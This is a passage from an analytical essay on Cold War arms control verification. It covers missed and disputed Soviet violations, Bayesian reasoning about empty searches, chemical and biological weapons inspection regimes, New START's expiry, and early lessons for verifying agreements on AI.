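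The most serious exception was the toxin charge. Officials called the alleged toxin use a violation from the start and never softened that judgment. In February 1987, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* reported that several recent studies of alleged attacks "have so far had no positive results", but concluded that there was "no basis for amending" the charge. The studies concerned continuing reports, so they did not directly refute the older allegations. But by then the government's own team in Thailand had reported that the evidence from Laos was too weak to support conclusions.

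The testing charge had a different weakness, which was that officials kept it as their default although the method behind it was in doubt. The same directive ordered a review of how analysts estimated Soviet yields but left the finding of a "likely violation" in place during the review. The charge stood for three more years.

### What the accusers missed

A list of accusations leaves out any violations that nobody noticed. At least two serious misses came to light from 1989 on, and there may have been a third.

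| Miss | What Washington had known or charged | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the biological weapons program | An offensive program, linked to at least seven military facilities | More than 40 Biopreparat sites and perhaps 60,000 staff in the whole program |
| SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe | Nothing before 1990 | 72 undeclared missiles in three countries; a probable INF violation in Washington's view |
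| Tiny nuclear experiments in trenches | No charge | One undated, second-hand account; a breach only if they took place after 1963 |

American officials correctly called the biological program a violation, but they did not know about most of the organisation that carried it out, which was their worst miss. The Novichok agents do not belong in the table, because no treaty in force at the time banned their development.

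Comparing the number of false alarms with the number of misses would be misleading, because undiscovered violations appear in neither count. The errors also differed greatly in importance. Mistaking a 150-kiloton test for a 300-kiloton one damaged relations and delayed a treaty. Underestimating the germ program left Western governments with a poor understanding of weapons that could have killed very large numbers of people.

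### Did small violations matter?

As a condition of approving START in 1992, the Senate required the president to list Soviet violations and acts of compliance and to compare their military significance. Hafemeister, who was on the staff of the committee that wrote this condition, thought the resulting report of March 1993 did this badly. It had 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison.

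The report's treatment of the INF Treaty was even more lopsided, with twenty times as much space for violations as for compliance. It noted that the Soviet Union had destroyed its declared missiles but gave no totals, although the Senate committee had already published them. It also left out the required information on inspections. It mentioned two stray SS-12s found at a base in Kazakhstan, but not the 718 missiles of that type that Soviet crews had destroyed. The comparison was one sentence, which concluded that the treaty had on balance "strengthened western security".

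Hafemeister's criticism is fair, even though he was defending a requirement he had helped to design. A count of breaches means little without a count of the obligations the government kept. He is less convincing when he argues that the INF Treaty was necessary for a peaceful end to the Cold War. The treaty achieved the destruction of missiles, but that does not show what would have happened without it.

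Few of the confirmed violations in the 1985 directive changed the military balance much. Reagan told Congress that the radioactive leaks had "no apparent military significance", and Hafemeister reaches the same conclusion about the Krasnoyarsk radar's usefulness for missile defense. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, however, argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and cited the SS-25 and missile-tracking radars as the most serious examples. That argument is strong for the SS-25, which gave the Soviet Union more than 200 mobile missiles that were hard to destroy. The germ program was potentially more dangerous than the SS-25 or the radars.

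Reagan's officials thought even small breaches revealed how Moscow regarded its promises, and this was their answer to critics who said they were making too much of them. Reagan complained that Soviet officials would not even discuss the leaks, and said this called into question their sincerity about arms control in general. The White House added in its 1984 summary that known violations made people suspect undetected ones.

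The Defense Department argued instead that if Washington accepted the Soviet method of counting throw-weight on the relatively small submarine missile, Moscow could later use it on the much larger SS-18. This is a sound reason to challenge a minor breach because it depends on what a precedent would allow, not on guesses about Soviet motives.

Accusations based on presumed Soviet intent were less reliable. In the autumn of 1985, American agencies drafted a message telling the Soviets that the Krasnoyarsk violation justified suspicion of their other missile defence work, even where the evidence was ambiguous. That reasoning supported the charge of a nationwide missile defence, which was not borne out. The Heritage Foundation had likewise used the Soviet record on other treaties to argue that Moscow was testing nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons.

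Past violations were weak evidence that the Soviet Union was cheating in any other program, because it broke its agreements for different reasons. Engineers failed to contain underground nuclear explosions, planners wanted a cheaper site for a radar, and the leadership hid a germ weapons program. The government also kept quiet about the SS-23s in allied countries while it destroyed its declared missiles under American inspection. Past violations did justify closer scrutiny, and general distrust of Moscow would have served Western governments well on germ weapons.

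## Why Western assumptions about compliance failed

American officials were right about most of the charges that later evidence could settle, but they badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program and held on to two accusations that were probably false. Competing explanations address what Western governments failed to see, why they made accusations too readily, and why they kept quiet about what they knew.

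### A treaty that seemed to cost nothing

The United States accepted the BWC without inspectors largely because its own officials did not want the weapons. President Nixon had already renounced them, a step that the State Department's documentary history of his presidency describes as meant to prepare the way for a treaty. A few years later Fred Iklé, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, recommended joining the convention. He admitted that verification in closed societies was difficult, particularly for the ban on development, but he called the weapons' military utility "dubious at best" because their effects were unpredictable and no army had experience of them. The convention therefore did "not deny us a militarily viable option", and verification mattered less.

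That was a fair account of what the United States was giving up, but it left out the risk if Moscow cheated, which depended on what Soviet leaders thought of germ weapons. In 1969, CIA analysts had supposed that Soviet generals shared American doubts about these weapons. Yet by the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons program, apparently persuaded that genetic engineering would produce much better weapons than the ones Iklé had in mind.

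A demand for inspectors might have produced no treaty. Although the Soviet Union did not always reject intrusive checks, SIPRI counted only six Soviet arms control proposals that included them, compared with twenty American ones. A few of the six were attached to calls for complete disarmament, which nobody expected to succeed. The low opinion of germ weapons explains why Washington did not insist on inspectors, and Iklé's statement is unusually direct evidence for this. It also helps explain why Western agencies then let their germ weapons specialists go.

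Western assumptions about compliance were also wrong about countries other than the Soviet Union. The University of Maryland's security research centre, CISSM (2019), notes that half a dozen or more states had decided to develop biological weapons by the end of the 1980s.

### Judging Moscow by Washington

Intelligence officers use the term mirror-imaging for the assumption that a foreign government reasons as one's own would. In its 1987 paper on verification, the Heritage Foundation accused supporters of the SALT agreements of this kind of error. It argued that they had assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating, that cheating was irrational because the treaties were valuable, and that any secret gains would be too small to matter. The foundation was hostile to SALT, but the confidence it described was real. Les Aspin (1979), in *The Verification of the SALT II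 Agreement*, maintained that American sensors were good enough to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage.

The Heritage Foundation went too far in declaring all these assumptions false. Its own earlier paper, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), had relied on one of them. The paper discussed the extra silos of 1973, which Washington had since accepted as launch-control posts, and called it implausible that Moscow would risk installing some 150 illegal missiles when it knew a program of that size would be detected.

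The risk of detection deters cheating only if someone in the other government weighs it. A study in the files of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, argued that Soviet belief in American sensors might be the main factor in Moscow's decisions about cheating. The planners who chose the cheaper site for the Krasnoyarsk radar apparently did not consider the risk of detection. For germ weapons, the low chance of detection favoured cheating. Anyone who applied the deterrence argument consistently should have expected compliance on missile silos and worried about cheating on germ weapons.

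Mirror-imaging misled critics of arms control as well as its supporters. Analysts who expected a Soviet germ test site to look like an American one misjudged Vozrozhdeniye island. Critics who could not believe that Moscow would keep its nuclear tests below the permitted yield misjudged those tests. Soviet weapons scientists likewise could not believe that Nixon had really given up germ weapons.

Amrom Katz, who later headed the verification section of the American arms control agency, thought the problem was partly the analysts themselves. In a secret paper from about 1970, since released by the NRO, he wrote that "good guys make lousy bad guys". The analysts were straightforward people who had spent their careers in government service, and they imagined cheating that suited their own talents, such as encrypted telemetry and false radio signals. He expected a clever opponent to use simpler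 tricks, such as leaving a badly camouflaged site for the Americans to find while the real work went on elsewhere. For about twelve years he had urged an exercise in which one team would hide weapons and another look for them, but nobody had run it.

There is little evidence that Western officials assumed one Soviet ministry's assurance committed the others. They took their complaints to Shevardnadze and Gorbachev because governments normally deal with foreign ministers and leaders, not necessarily because they thought these men controlled the laboratories. Such an assumption would have been unsafe, since the defence minister could make the Foreign Ministry back down within days, as he did over germ weapons in January 1990. A diplomat could have given an honest assurance that the military had no intention of honouring.

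### "We have never found anything that the Russians have successfully hidden"

The newspaper column *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?* (Moss, 1979) took this remark from a study of verification that Katz had just published. The remark describes a selection problem. An intelligence agency's files include only the hidden objects whose concealment failed, so even a long list of discoveries cannot show what proportion of hidden objects the agency finds.

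In a report that Katz reviewed in his secret paper, the CIA judged that Soviet attempts to deceive satellites had been infrequent and mostly poorly contrived. But its analysts could assess only the attempts they had noticed, and Katz suspected that Moscow might want them to reach that conclusion.

Katz saw a second bias in the record. Nuclear deterrence works only if the enemy knows roughly what weapons a country has, so Soviet leaders had reason to let the Americans count their missiles. American intelligence owed its success partly to this "peculiar form of Soviet cooperation", as well as to its own hard work. Katz's point about missiles applies with more force to germ weapons, because after 1972 the Soviet Union could not reveal them to deter an enemy without admitting that it had broken a treaty. The satellites' success in finding silos was therefore a poor guide to how well they would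 detect weapons work in laboratories.

To show what satellites might miss, Katz described a way to hide 500 missiles in light factories. These look much the same everywhere, and nobody can tell from above whether one makes toys or batteries. Builders could keep ordinary production going around the edge of each factory floor, dig a hole in the middle at night, when satellites could not take pictures, and lower one missile into it.

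Katz's audiences usually replied that a few such sites might escape detection but 500 could not. If analysts had a 1 per cent chance of spotting each site, the chance of missing all 500 would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. Katz answered that this calculation treats the sites as independent, but a disguise that works at one site may work at all of them. Biopreparat supports his argument, since more than forty sites shared one civilian cover and satellites did not expose it. However, a single person who understands a shared cover can give away the whole network, as Pasechnik did. Katz had anticipated this too, complaining that satellites were drawing money and interest away from other methods and writing that the country needed "better spies and defectors".

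People can also use his remark to justify any suspicion. While the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, Reason's *Trust But Verify* asked whether the Soviet Union might be hiding SS-20s, perhaps inside SS-25 canisters, and even whether the missiles had ever existed. If finding nothing counts as proof of good hiding, no evidence can clear a government. INF inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk to check the canisters, and no hidden SS-20 force has come to light since the Soviet Union collapsed.

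### An illustration with Bayes' rule

How much reassurance an empty search gives depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

chance of cheating after an empty search = (C × M) ÷ (C × M + H)

C is the chance, estimated before the search, that a state is cheating, H is the chance that it is honest (1 − C), and M is the chance that the search would miss a violation. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with C starting at 30 per cent and no false alarms.

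| Search that finds nothing | Chance of missing a real violation | Calculation | Remaining chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant radar, found 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.70) | about 2% |
| Hidden laboratories, found with 10% probability a year, after ten years | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 | 0.105 ÷ (0.105 + 0.70) | about 13% |
| The same laboratories, if every year's search has the same blind spot | 0.90 | 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.70) | about 28% |

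The last row applies Katz's point about independence to searches repeated over time. If satellites cannot distinguish a germ factory from a vaccine factory in the first year, they probably cannot in the tenth, so a decade of empty searches is little better evidence of compliance than a single one.

Even the figure for the radar holds only if someone looks in the right place. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Krasnoyarsk radar went unseen for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for it. Katz had mentioned that satellites photographed many areas nobody searched carefully. A large radar takes years to build, though, so analysts had several chances to find it.

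The formula also shows why visible weapons caused fewer arguments. Suppose a more suspicious person initially puts the chance of cheating at 60 per cent. If a search for a radar finds nothing, that estimate falls to about 7 per cent, close to the other person's 2 per cent. If ten years of independent searches for laboratories find nothing, the two estimates are still 34 and 13 per cent. When evidence is this weak, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they already believed.

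### Two political camps

In the United States, what people believed beforehand often depended on their view of arms control. SIPRI describes Reagan administration officials who said a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be unverifiable, many of whom opposed any such ban. Nixon had used the same tactic earlier, when he told his chief SALT negotiator to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, though he must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept. SIPRI also accepts that most worries about verification were genuine, and that it is difficult to distinguish them from tactical ones.

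Everard reports in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration* that an official advisory committee alleged a pattern of Soviet violations going back to 1958. The committee listed as material breaches four SALT matters that the State Department had not considered violations in 1978. Reagan cited the committee's independence, but nine of its twelve members sat on the board of the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that had campaigned against SALT II. These ties do not refute the charges, one of which concerned the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they do mean that the advisory committee's agreement with Reagan added little independent support.

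Some critics did not think the main issue was whether a particular charge was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who had advised the SALT delegation, complained that the debate over violations was full of quibbling over "technical and legalistic trivia" and distracted attention from American military strength.

The toxin accusation shows most clearly how officials can read contrary evidence as support for what they already believe. The government treated the pollen in the yellow spots as confirmation of its case, although the pollen was a clue that later undid that case. According to Meselson and Robinson, the first official to link the spots publicly with honeybees was Gary Crocker, a government intelligence officer. In November 1982 he told reporters that the pollen in the samples was the kind a honeybee would take from flowers, but he offered this as an explanation of how the weapon worked,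 adding that the grains were the right size to stay in the body. The following month Kenneth Adelman, an American diplomat, told the United Nations that there was good evidence of commercially produced pollen as a carrier for the toxins. Meselson and Robinson were parties to the dispute, but the officials' words are on record.

The charge about nuclear tests had a more mixed origin. Scientists chose a cautious site correction in 1977 under Carter, who wanted arms control, so politics does not explain their choice. Hafemeister believes politics does explain why the charge was still being made ten years later.

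Defenders of arms control made the opposite mistake and were reluctant to acknowledge violations. The members of Congress who toured the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987 would not yet call it a violation, and Everard still took that view after the Soviet Union had admitted the breach. Moss, citing public testimony by former CIA analysts, wrote that there had been efforts to hush up evidence of Soviet SALT violations even under President Ford.

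It is harder to show that political sympathy made people discount the biological evidence. Meselson, who had helped bring about the BWC, at first found the tainted-meat story plausible but later disproved it. Some scientists may have found the Soviet account more attractive because they wanted the convention to succeed, but Meselson's conduct is equally consistent with an honest judgement based on poor evidence.

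### What false alarms did to true ones

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, argues that the yellow rain affair did lasting harm. Many friends and allies of the United States concluded that it "could not be trusted to keep the evidence straight". He cites later doubts about American claims on Iranian weapons programs and on a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the United States bombed. He also notes that other governments may find it convenient to dispute evidence, because accepting it would oblige them to act.

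Lost credibility does the most harm when outsiders must take a government's word for secret evidence. The true charge about Soviet germ weapons was particularly vulnerable. Reagan's February 1985 directive had combined it with the toxin charge in a single judgment, so anyone who rejected the toxin charge had a reason to distrust the germ weapons charge too. The radar charge suffered much less because it rested on features that Soviet officials did not dispute, such as the radar's location.

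This can explain why true warnings about germ weapons persuaded few people in the 1980s, but not why Western agencies knew so little about Biopreparat. The organisation had already existed for seven years when Haig first publicly accused Moscow's allies.

### Iklé's question

Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would not deter a government that expected to gain more from cheating than it would lose. In a 1961 article, he asked what happens after a government detects a violation.

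In the article, which Roberts summarises, Iklé doubted that the usual penalties would be enough. He thought the world would soon forget a violation. The injured country could rebuild the weapons it had given up, but this would only restore the earlier balance, so a government might cheat on the principle of "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country would have to go further and accept heavier military spending and a sharper arms race. Iklé foresaw that it might refuse because it had "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion".

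Katz agreed that abandoning a treaty was "an almost empty threat". He recalled that when the Soviet Union openly resumed atmospheric nuclear testing in 1961, Americans picketed the White House to demand that the United States keep to the moratorium. In 1970 the United States had hard evidence that a ceasefire between Israel and Egypt had been violated, but chose not to upset the peace talks. The Reagan administration's failure to agree on declaring a material breach over Krasnoyarsk fits his prediction. Refusing to sign a new treaty worked better, because it did not require the United States to abandon an old one.

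The clearest documented example of Iklé's reluctant victim concerns the SS-23s in Eastern Europe. Hafemeister quotes the first Bush administration telling a senator who asked about the missiles' fate that it would keep pressing for their destruction, but that delaying the benefits of START until then was not in the national interest. This was a sensible choice, since the missiles by then posed little threat.

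The restraint over germ weapons was more serious. President Bush did not mention them at Malta, weeks after Pasechnik defected, and the protests of 1990 were private. Washington was negotiating START and wanted Gorbachev to survive politically, so Iklé's explanation fits. But governments had other reasons for silence. They needed time to check Pasechnik's story, and they may also have wanted to protect sources and thought a public accusation would strengthen the generals. Private pressure did win the first visits to Biopreparat.

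### What the record can separate

Politics was probably not the main reason Western governments missed Biopreparat. Nixon, Ford, Carter and Reagan held very different views of Moscow, and none of them learned the extent of the program while in office. British analysts were surer than the Americans that it existed, but they also lacked the details until Pasechnik defected. The American agencies that missed Biopreparat correctly identified the Krasnoyarsk radar from photographs. The best-supported explanation is therefore that officials thought germ weapons had little military value, accepted a treaty without inspectors, and relied on sensors that could not tell one kind of laboratory from another.

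It is hard to say whether the West's low opinion of germ weapons or the shortage of evidence did more harm, because each reinforced the other. Agencies that saw little threat employed few specialists, and so found little sign of one. The records also do not show how far mirror-imaging shaped particular judgments after 1972. The Federation of American Scientists reports that an unknown number of American intelligence reports on the Soviet program are still classified.

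Political commitment best explains why the toxin and nuclear testing charges lasted so long after the evidence had weakened. It is a less certain explanation of how they began, since frightened refugees and a cautious seismic correction could have misled officials of any party. The silence of 1989 and 1990 came too late to explain the original failure, and no published American or British document shows whether the two governments kept silent to protect START, their sources or Gorbachev.

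## What later arms agreements did with these lessons

Negotiators applied the lessons of the Soviet record most readily to missiles and nuclear tests. Under SALT II, the two governments had argued for years about whether encrypting telemetry impeded verification. START, signed in 1991, banned nearly all telemetry encryption and required each side to hand over recordings of its test flights. A 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty let each country measure the other's larger explosions at the test site, so neither had to rely on a disputed seismic correction. Chemical and biological weapons were harder to police because the equipment used to make them also has civilian uses.

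### Declarations and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provided for inspectors, which the BWC lacked. Each member declares its chemical weapons, the factories that made them and civilian plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects these sites and monitors the destruction of weapons. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) reports that members have destroyed all 72,304 tons they declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

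The convention also provides a way to check for undeclared weapons, which the INF Treaty lacked when the SS-23s were in Eastern Europe. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

The inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they land, and the host then has up to 108 hours to admit them to the site. A violator could therefore have as little as five days to clean up, though the inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime. The host may use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. If inspectors send samples abroad, at least two laboratories must test them. This rule would have exposed the problems with the yellow rain evidence much sooner.

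There is no public record of any government requesting a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took force in 1997. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes preparations that members first asked the Secretariat to maintain in 2003. A law journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma.

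Governments have understandable reasons not to request an inspection. They must name a site, which may reveal how they learned of it, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. But a potential cheat has less to fear from a procedure that nobody has used in almost thirty years.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons program. According to SIPRI, inspectors were thought to have overseen its elimination by 2016. But OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Bashar al-Assad's government did not explain them satisfactorily.

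After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let OPCW teams search for what he had hidden. The OPCW's head told members in July 2025 that he had no doubt the former government had tried to mislead the organisation (OPCW, 2025). In January 2026, after delays caused by poor security, a team reached a military base that held undeclared items (OPCW, 2026). Another search in May found dozens of munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

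As at Sverdlovsk, investigators needed a change of government to get the full story. Syria's declaration was still useful because it gave inspectors specific claims to test. They doubted it long before Assad fell, but they could not force him to correct it.

The OPCW may now have to pause the destruction of Syrian munitions for lack of money. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share.

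### The biological protocol of 2001

In 1994, BWC members agreed to negotiate a legally binding protocol that would use some of the same tools. By the spring of 2001, the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare their biodefence programs, highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would visit some declared sites at random, ask about unclear declarations and investigate suspected breaches.

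On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the text and that further redrafting would not fix it. He gave several reasons:

- Almost any competent laboratory or vaccine plant could do forbidden work, so the declarations and visits would not tell Washington who was complying.
- Visitors might learn secrets about American defences against germ weapons.
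- Drug and biotechnology companies might lose trade secrets.
- The protocol might weaken controls on exports of dual-use equipment.

Biopreparat's history lends weight to Mahley's first point, since random visitors would have had no Pasechnik to guide them.

Supporters of the protocol replied that its purpose was to make cheating riskier, since no system could guarantee detection. A government that hid weapons work in a declared plant would have to keep its paperwork, equipment and staff's answers consistent for years. They also argued that managed access could protect commercial secrets, as it had during the Russian visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool. And they complained that American negotiators had helped weaken the rules on visits before rejecting the protocol as too weak.

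Some critics suspected that biodefence secrecy mattered most. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant from commercial equipment. American officials called both projects defensive. Visitors would have had to judge the purpose of each project, as Kelly's teams did at sites in Russia.

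Mahley was right that the protocol fell short of effective verification. But rejecting it left BWC members without even the limited right to visit a laboratory and ask questions. The alternatives the United States offered later that year relied mostly on national laws and codes of conduct.

### The BWC talks in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when BWC members created a working group to strengthen the convention. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), by the analyst Richard Guthrie, notes that the group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and continued its work into 2026.

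By February 2026 delegates agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group, this one on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes their remaining disputes. Some objected to the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" because they thought voluntary verification could not work. The United States wanted the group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Other delegations wanted it to cover more of the convention, and some of them wanted to include the promise to share peaceful technology.

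The August session settled almost all the wording on what the verification group would discuss. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the whole draft, formally or informally. However, every agreed paragraph lapses if the report as a whole fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

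The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, the verification group would begin discussing measures only after the 2027 conference, 55 years after the BWC opened for signature.

### Artificial intelligence without inspectors

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would help enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes some uses for such a system that would need no new treaty rights.

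BWC members file their yearly declarations in several languages and formats. Software could translate these, compare them across years and flag missing or contradictory answers. It could also search scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchasing records for changes that might justify a question, such as a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing or bought far more equipment than usual. Human analysts would decide whether to ask the question through the convention's consultation procedure.

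Such clues have helped before. American analysts inferred from Soviet publications that scientists were genetically altering germs, and United Nations inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons program partly through its imports of growth medium. A system that found these patterns faster would be useful, especially to governments with few specialists.

The system would still depend on what governments reveal. In 2025, 113 members filed declarations, but 74 of them restricted access, leaving 39 that the public could read. Using only public data would therefore subject the most open countries to the most scrutiny. Members can read one another's restricted declarations, so they could agree to include them. But that would not expose a government that repeats the same false answer every year, and it would show no inconsistency in Russia's "nothing new to declare".

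AI also cannot tell from a purchase order what a fermenter contains or why its owner wants it. More documents help little if they all reflect the same cover story, and a hostile government could plant misleading ones. Verification would still require samples, interviews and access to buildings. If members allowed visits, AI might help plan them or analyse the genes of microbes collected on site.

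As of March 2026, nobody had used AI tools for BWC reporting, according to Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*. They describe proposals to use AI to detect weapons programs or support verification as "largely untested". The Georgetown article suggests a voluntary one-year trial using declarations and open sources. This is a sensible start, provided nobody treats a lack of warnings as evidence of compliance.

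### Russia's 9M729 missile

Missile treaties gave inspectors much better access, but Russia still broke one of them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, and later identified the weapon as the 9M729. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American officials relied on their own intelligence.

The treaty let a country test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, even beyond 500 km. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test might have looked legal alone, but together they showed that the 9M729 was a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

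Russian officials said that the 9M729 missile had a range of only 480 km. They displayed an empty one in January 2019, but this could not show how far a fuelled missile would fly. Russia also accused the United States of a violation, because American missile defence sites in Europe used a launcher that fired cruise missiles from ships. The United States denied that the land version could fire them, but in August 2019, after leaving the INF Treaty, it fired a cruise missile on land from a launcher of the same family. The test made the Russian complaint look more reasonable, but it did not make the 9M729 legal.

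The United States had raised the matter privately in 2013 and in the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017. Russia deployed the missile anyway. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

In Arms Control Wonk, Michael Krepon compares the 9M729 episode with the Krasnoyarsk radar. He guesses that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover weapons that Gorbachev had given away over its objections, and that President Putin agreed. He argues that Moscow used an unconvincing cover story both times. Krepon calls his assessment "speculative", and no Russian document yet supports it. The motives also probably differed, since the Soviet Union saved money by building the radar where it did, while the 9M729 gave Russia a new military capability.

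Washington had leverage over the Krasnoyarsk radar because Gorbachev wanted a new treaty, but it had nothing that Putin wanted more than the 9M729 missile. American officials detected the missile years before Russia deployed it, early enough to meet Nitze's requirement for timely detection, but they could not deny Russia the benefit of the violation.

### The end of New START

The last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors could visit bases with deployed weapons and check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. The other eight covered sites with only non-deployed weapons. The two sides exchanged detailed data twice a year, reported movements of their weapons and could share telemetry from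 up to five test flights a year.

Most of New START's verification had stopped long before the treaty expired. Inspectors last visited in March 2020, when the pandemic began. Russia blocked their return in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, which ended the regular data exchanges. The treaty's expiry removed the legal basis for resuming inspections and data exchanges, along with the ban on interfering with the other side's satellites or hiding weapons from them.

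No agreement has replaced these rights. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. But Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that there was no dialogue. According to the newspaper, Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

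In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries.

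### Measuring verification

Researchers at a two-day event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026 tried to compare such rules numerically. In Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, the result is an index from 0 to 100 for 31 arms control agreements. It combines six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2)
- the depth of inspectors' access (weight 2)
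- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them (weight 1.5)
- how many stages of a weapon's life the rules cover (weight 1.5)
- whether inspectors are independent of the parties (a lower weight)
- provisions on national technical means (a lower weight)

| Agreement | Score | Access that the agreement provides |
|---|---|---|
| START | 58.69 | Inspections of declared sites and monitoring of missile factories |
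| New START | 56.84 | Up to 18 inspections a year |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Inspections of declared sites and monitoring of one factory in each country |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 | International inspectors at nuclear sites |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.47 | Observation flights |
| BWC | 18.82 | None |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 | Inspections of any station at any time |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the US-Soviet treaties to politics as well as the danger of the weapons, because each side could demand the same access from the other. This explanation fits the history of the INF Treaty, though a comparison of 31 very different agreements cannot prove it.

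The ranking depends on the chosen weights, which users can change in an online tool. Some results are odd whatever the weights are meant to capture. The Antarctic Treaty scores below the BWC, even though it lets observers enter any station freely and the BWC has no inspectors. The index also measures treaties' written rules rather than how they work in practice. New START earns almost 57 points although no inspections took place during its last six years, and the INF Treaty earns 54 although American inspectors found none of the SS-23s in Eastern Europe.

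## What the record implies for verifying AI agreements

An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit the specialised chips that run AI systems, the largest training runs (the long calculations that produce a new AI model), certain kinds of research, or how companies and armies use finished models. The Soviet record is encouraging about verifying some of these limits and discouraging about others.

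No treaty in force in December 2026 sets such a limit. The closest is a convention that the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cap chips or training, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union.

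The United States and China have gone no further than talks and a statement of principle. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements that mention exchanging views on risks and benefits, but not limits on AI. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle would be very hard to check, because a weapon that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

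### Early proposals

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how well nuclear agreements had detected cheating and found no known major failure in the strongest systems, including the INF Treaty's. Weaker predecessors had failed, including an early international inspection system that concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear negotiators had already managed. Governments would first need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a modest verification system they could expand quickly.

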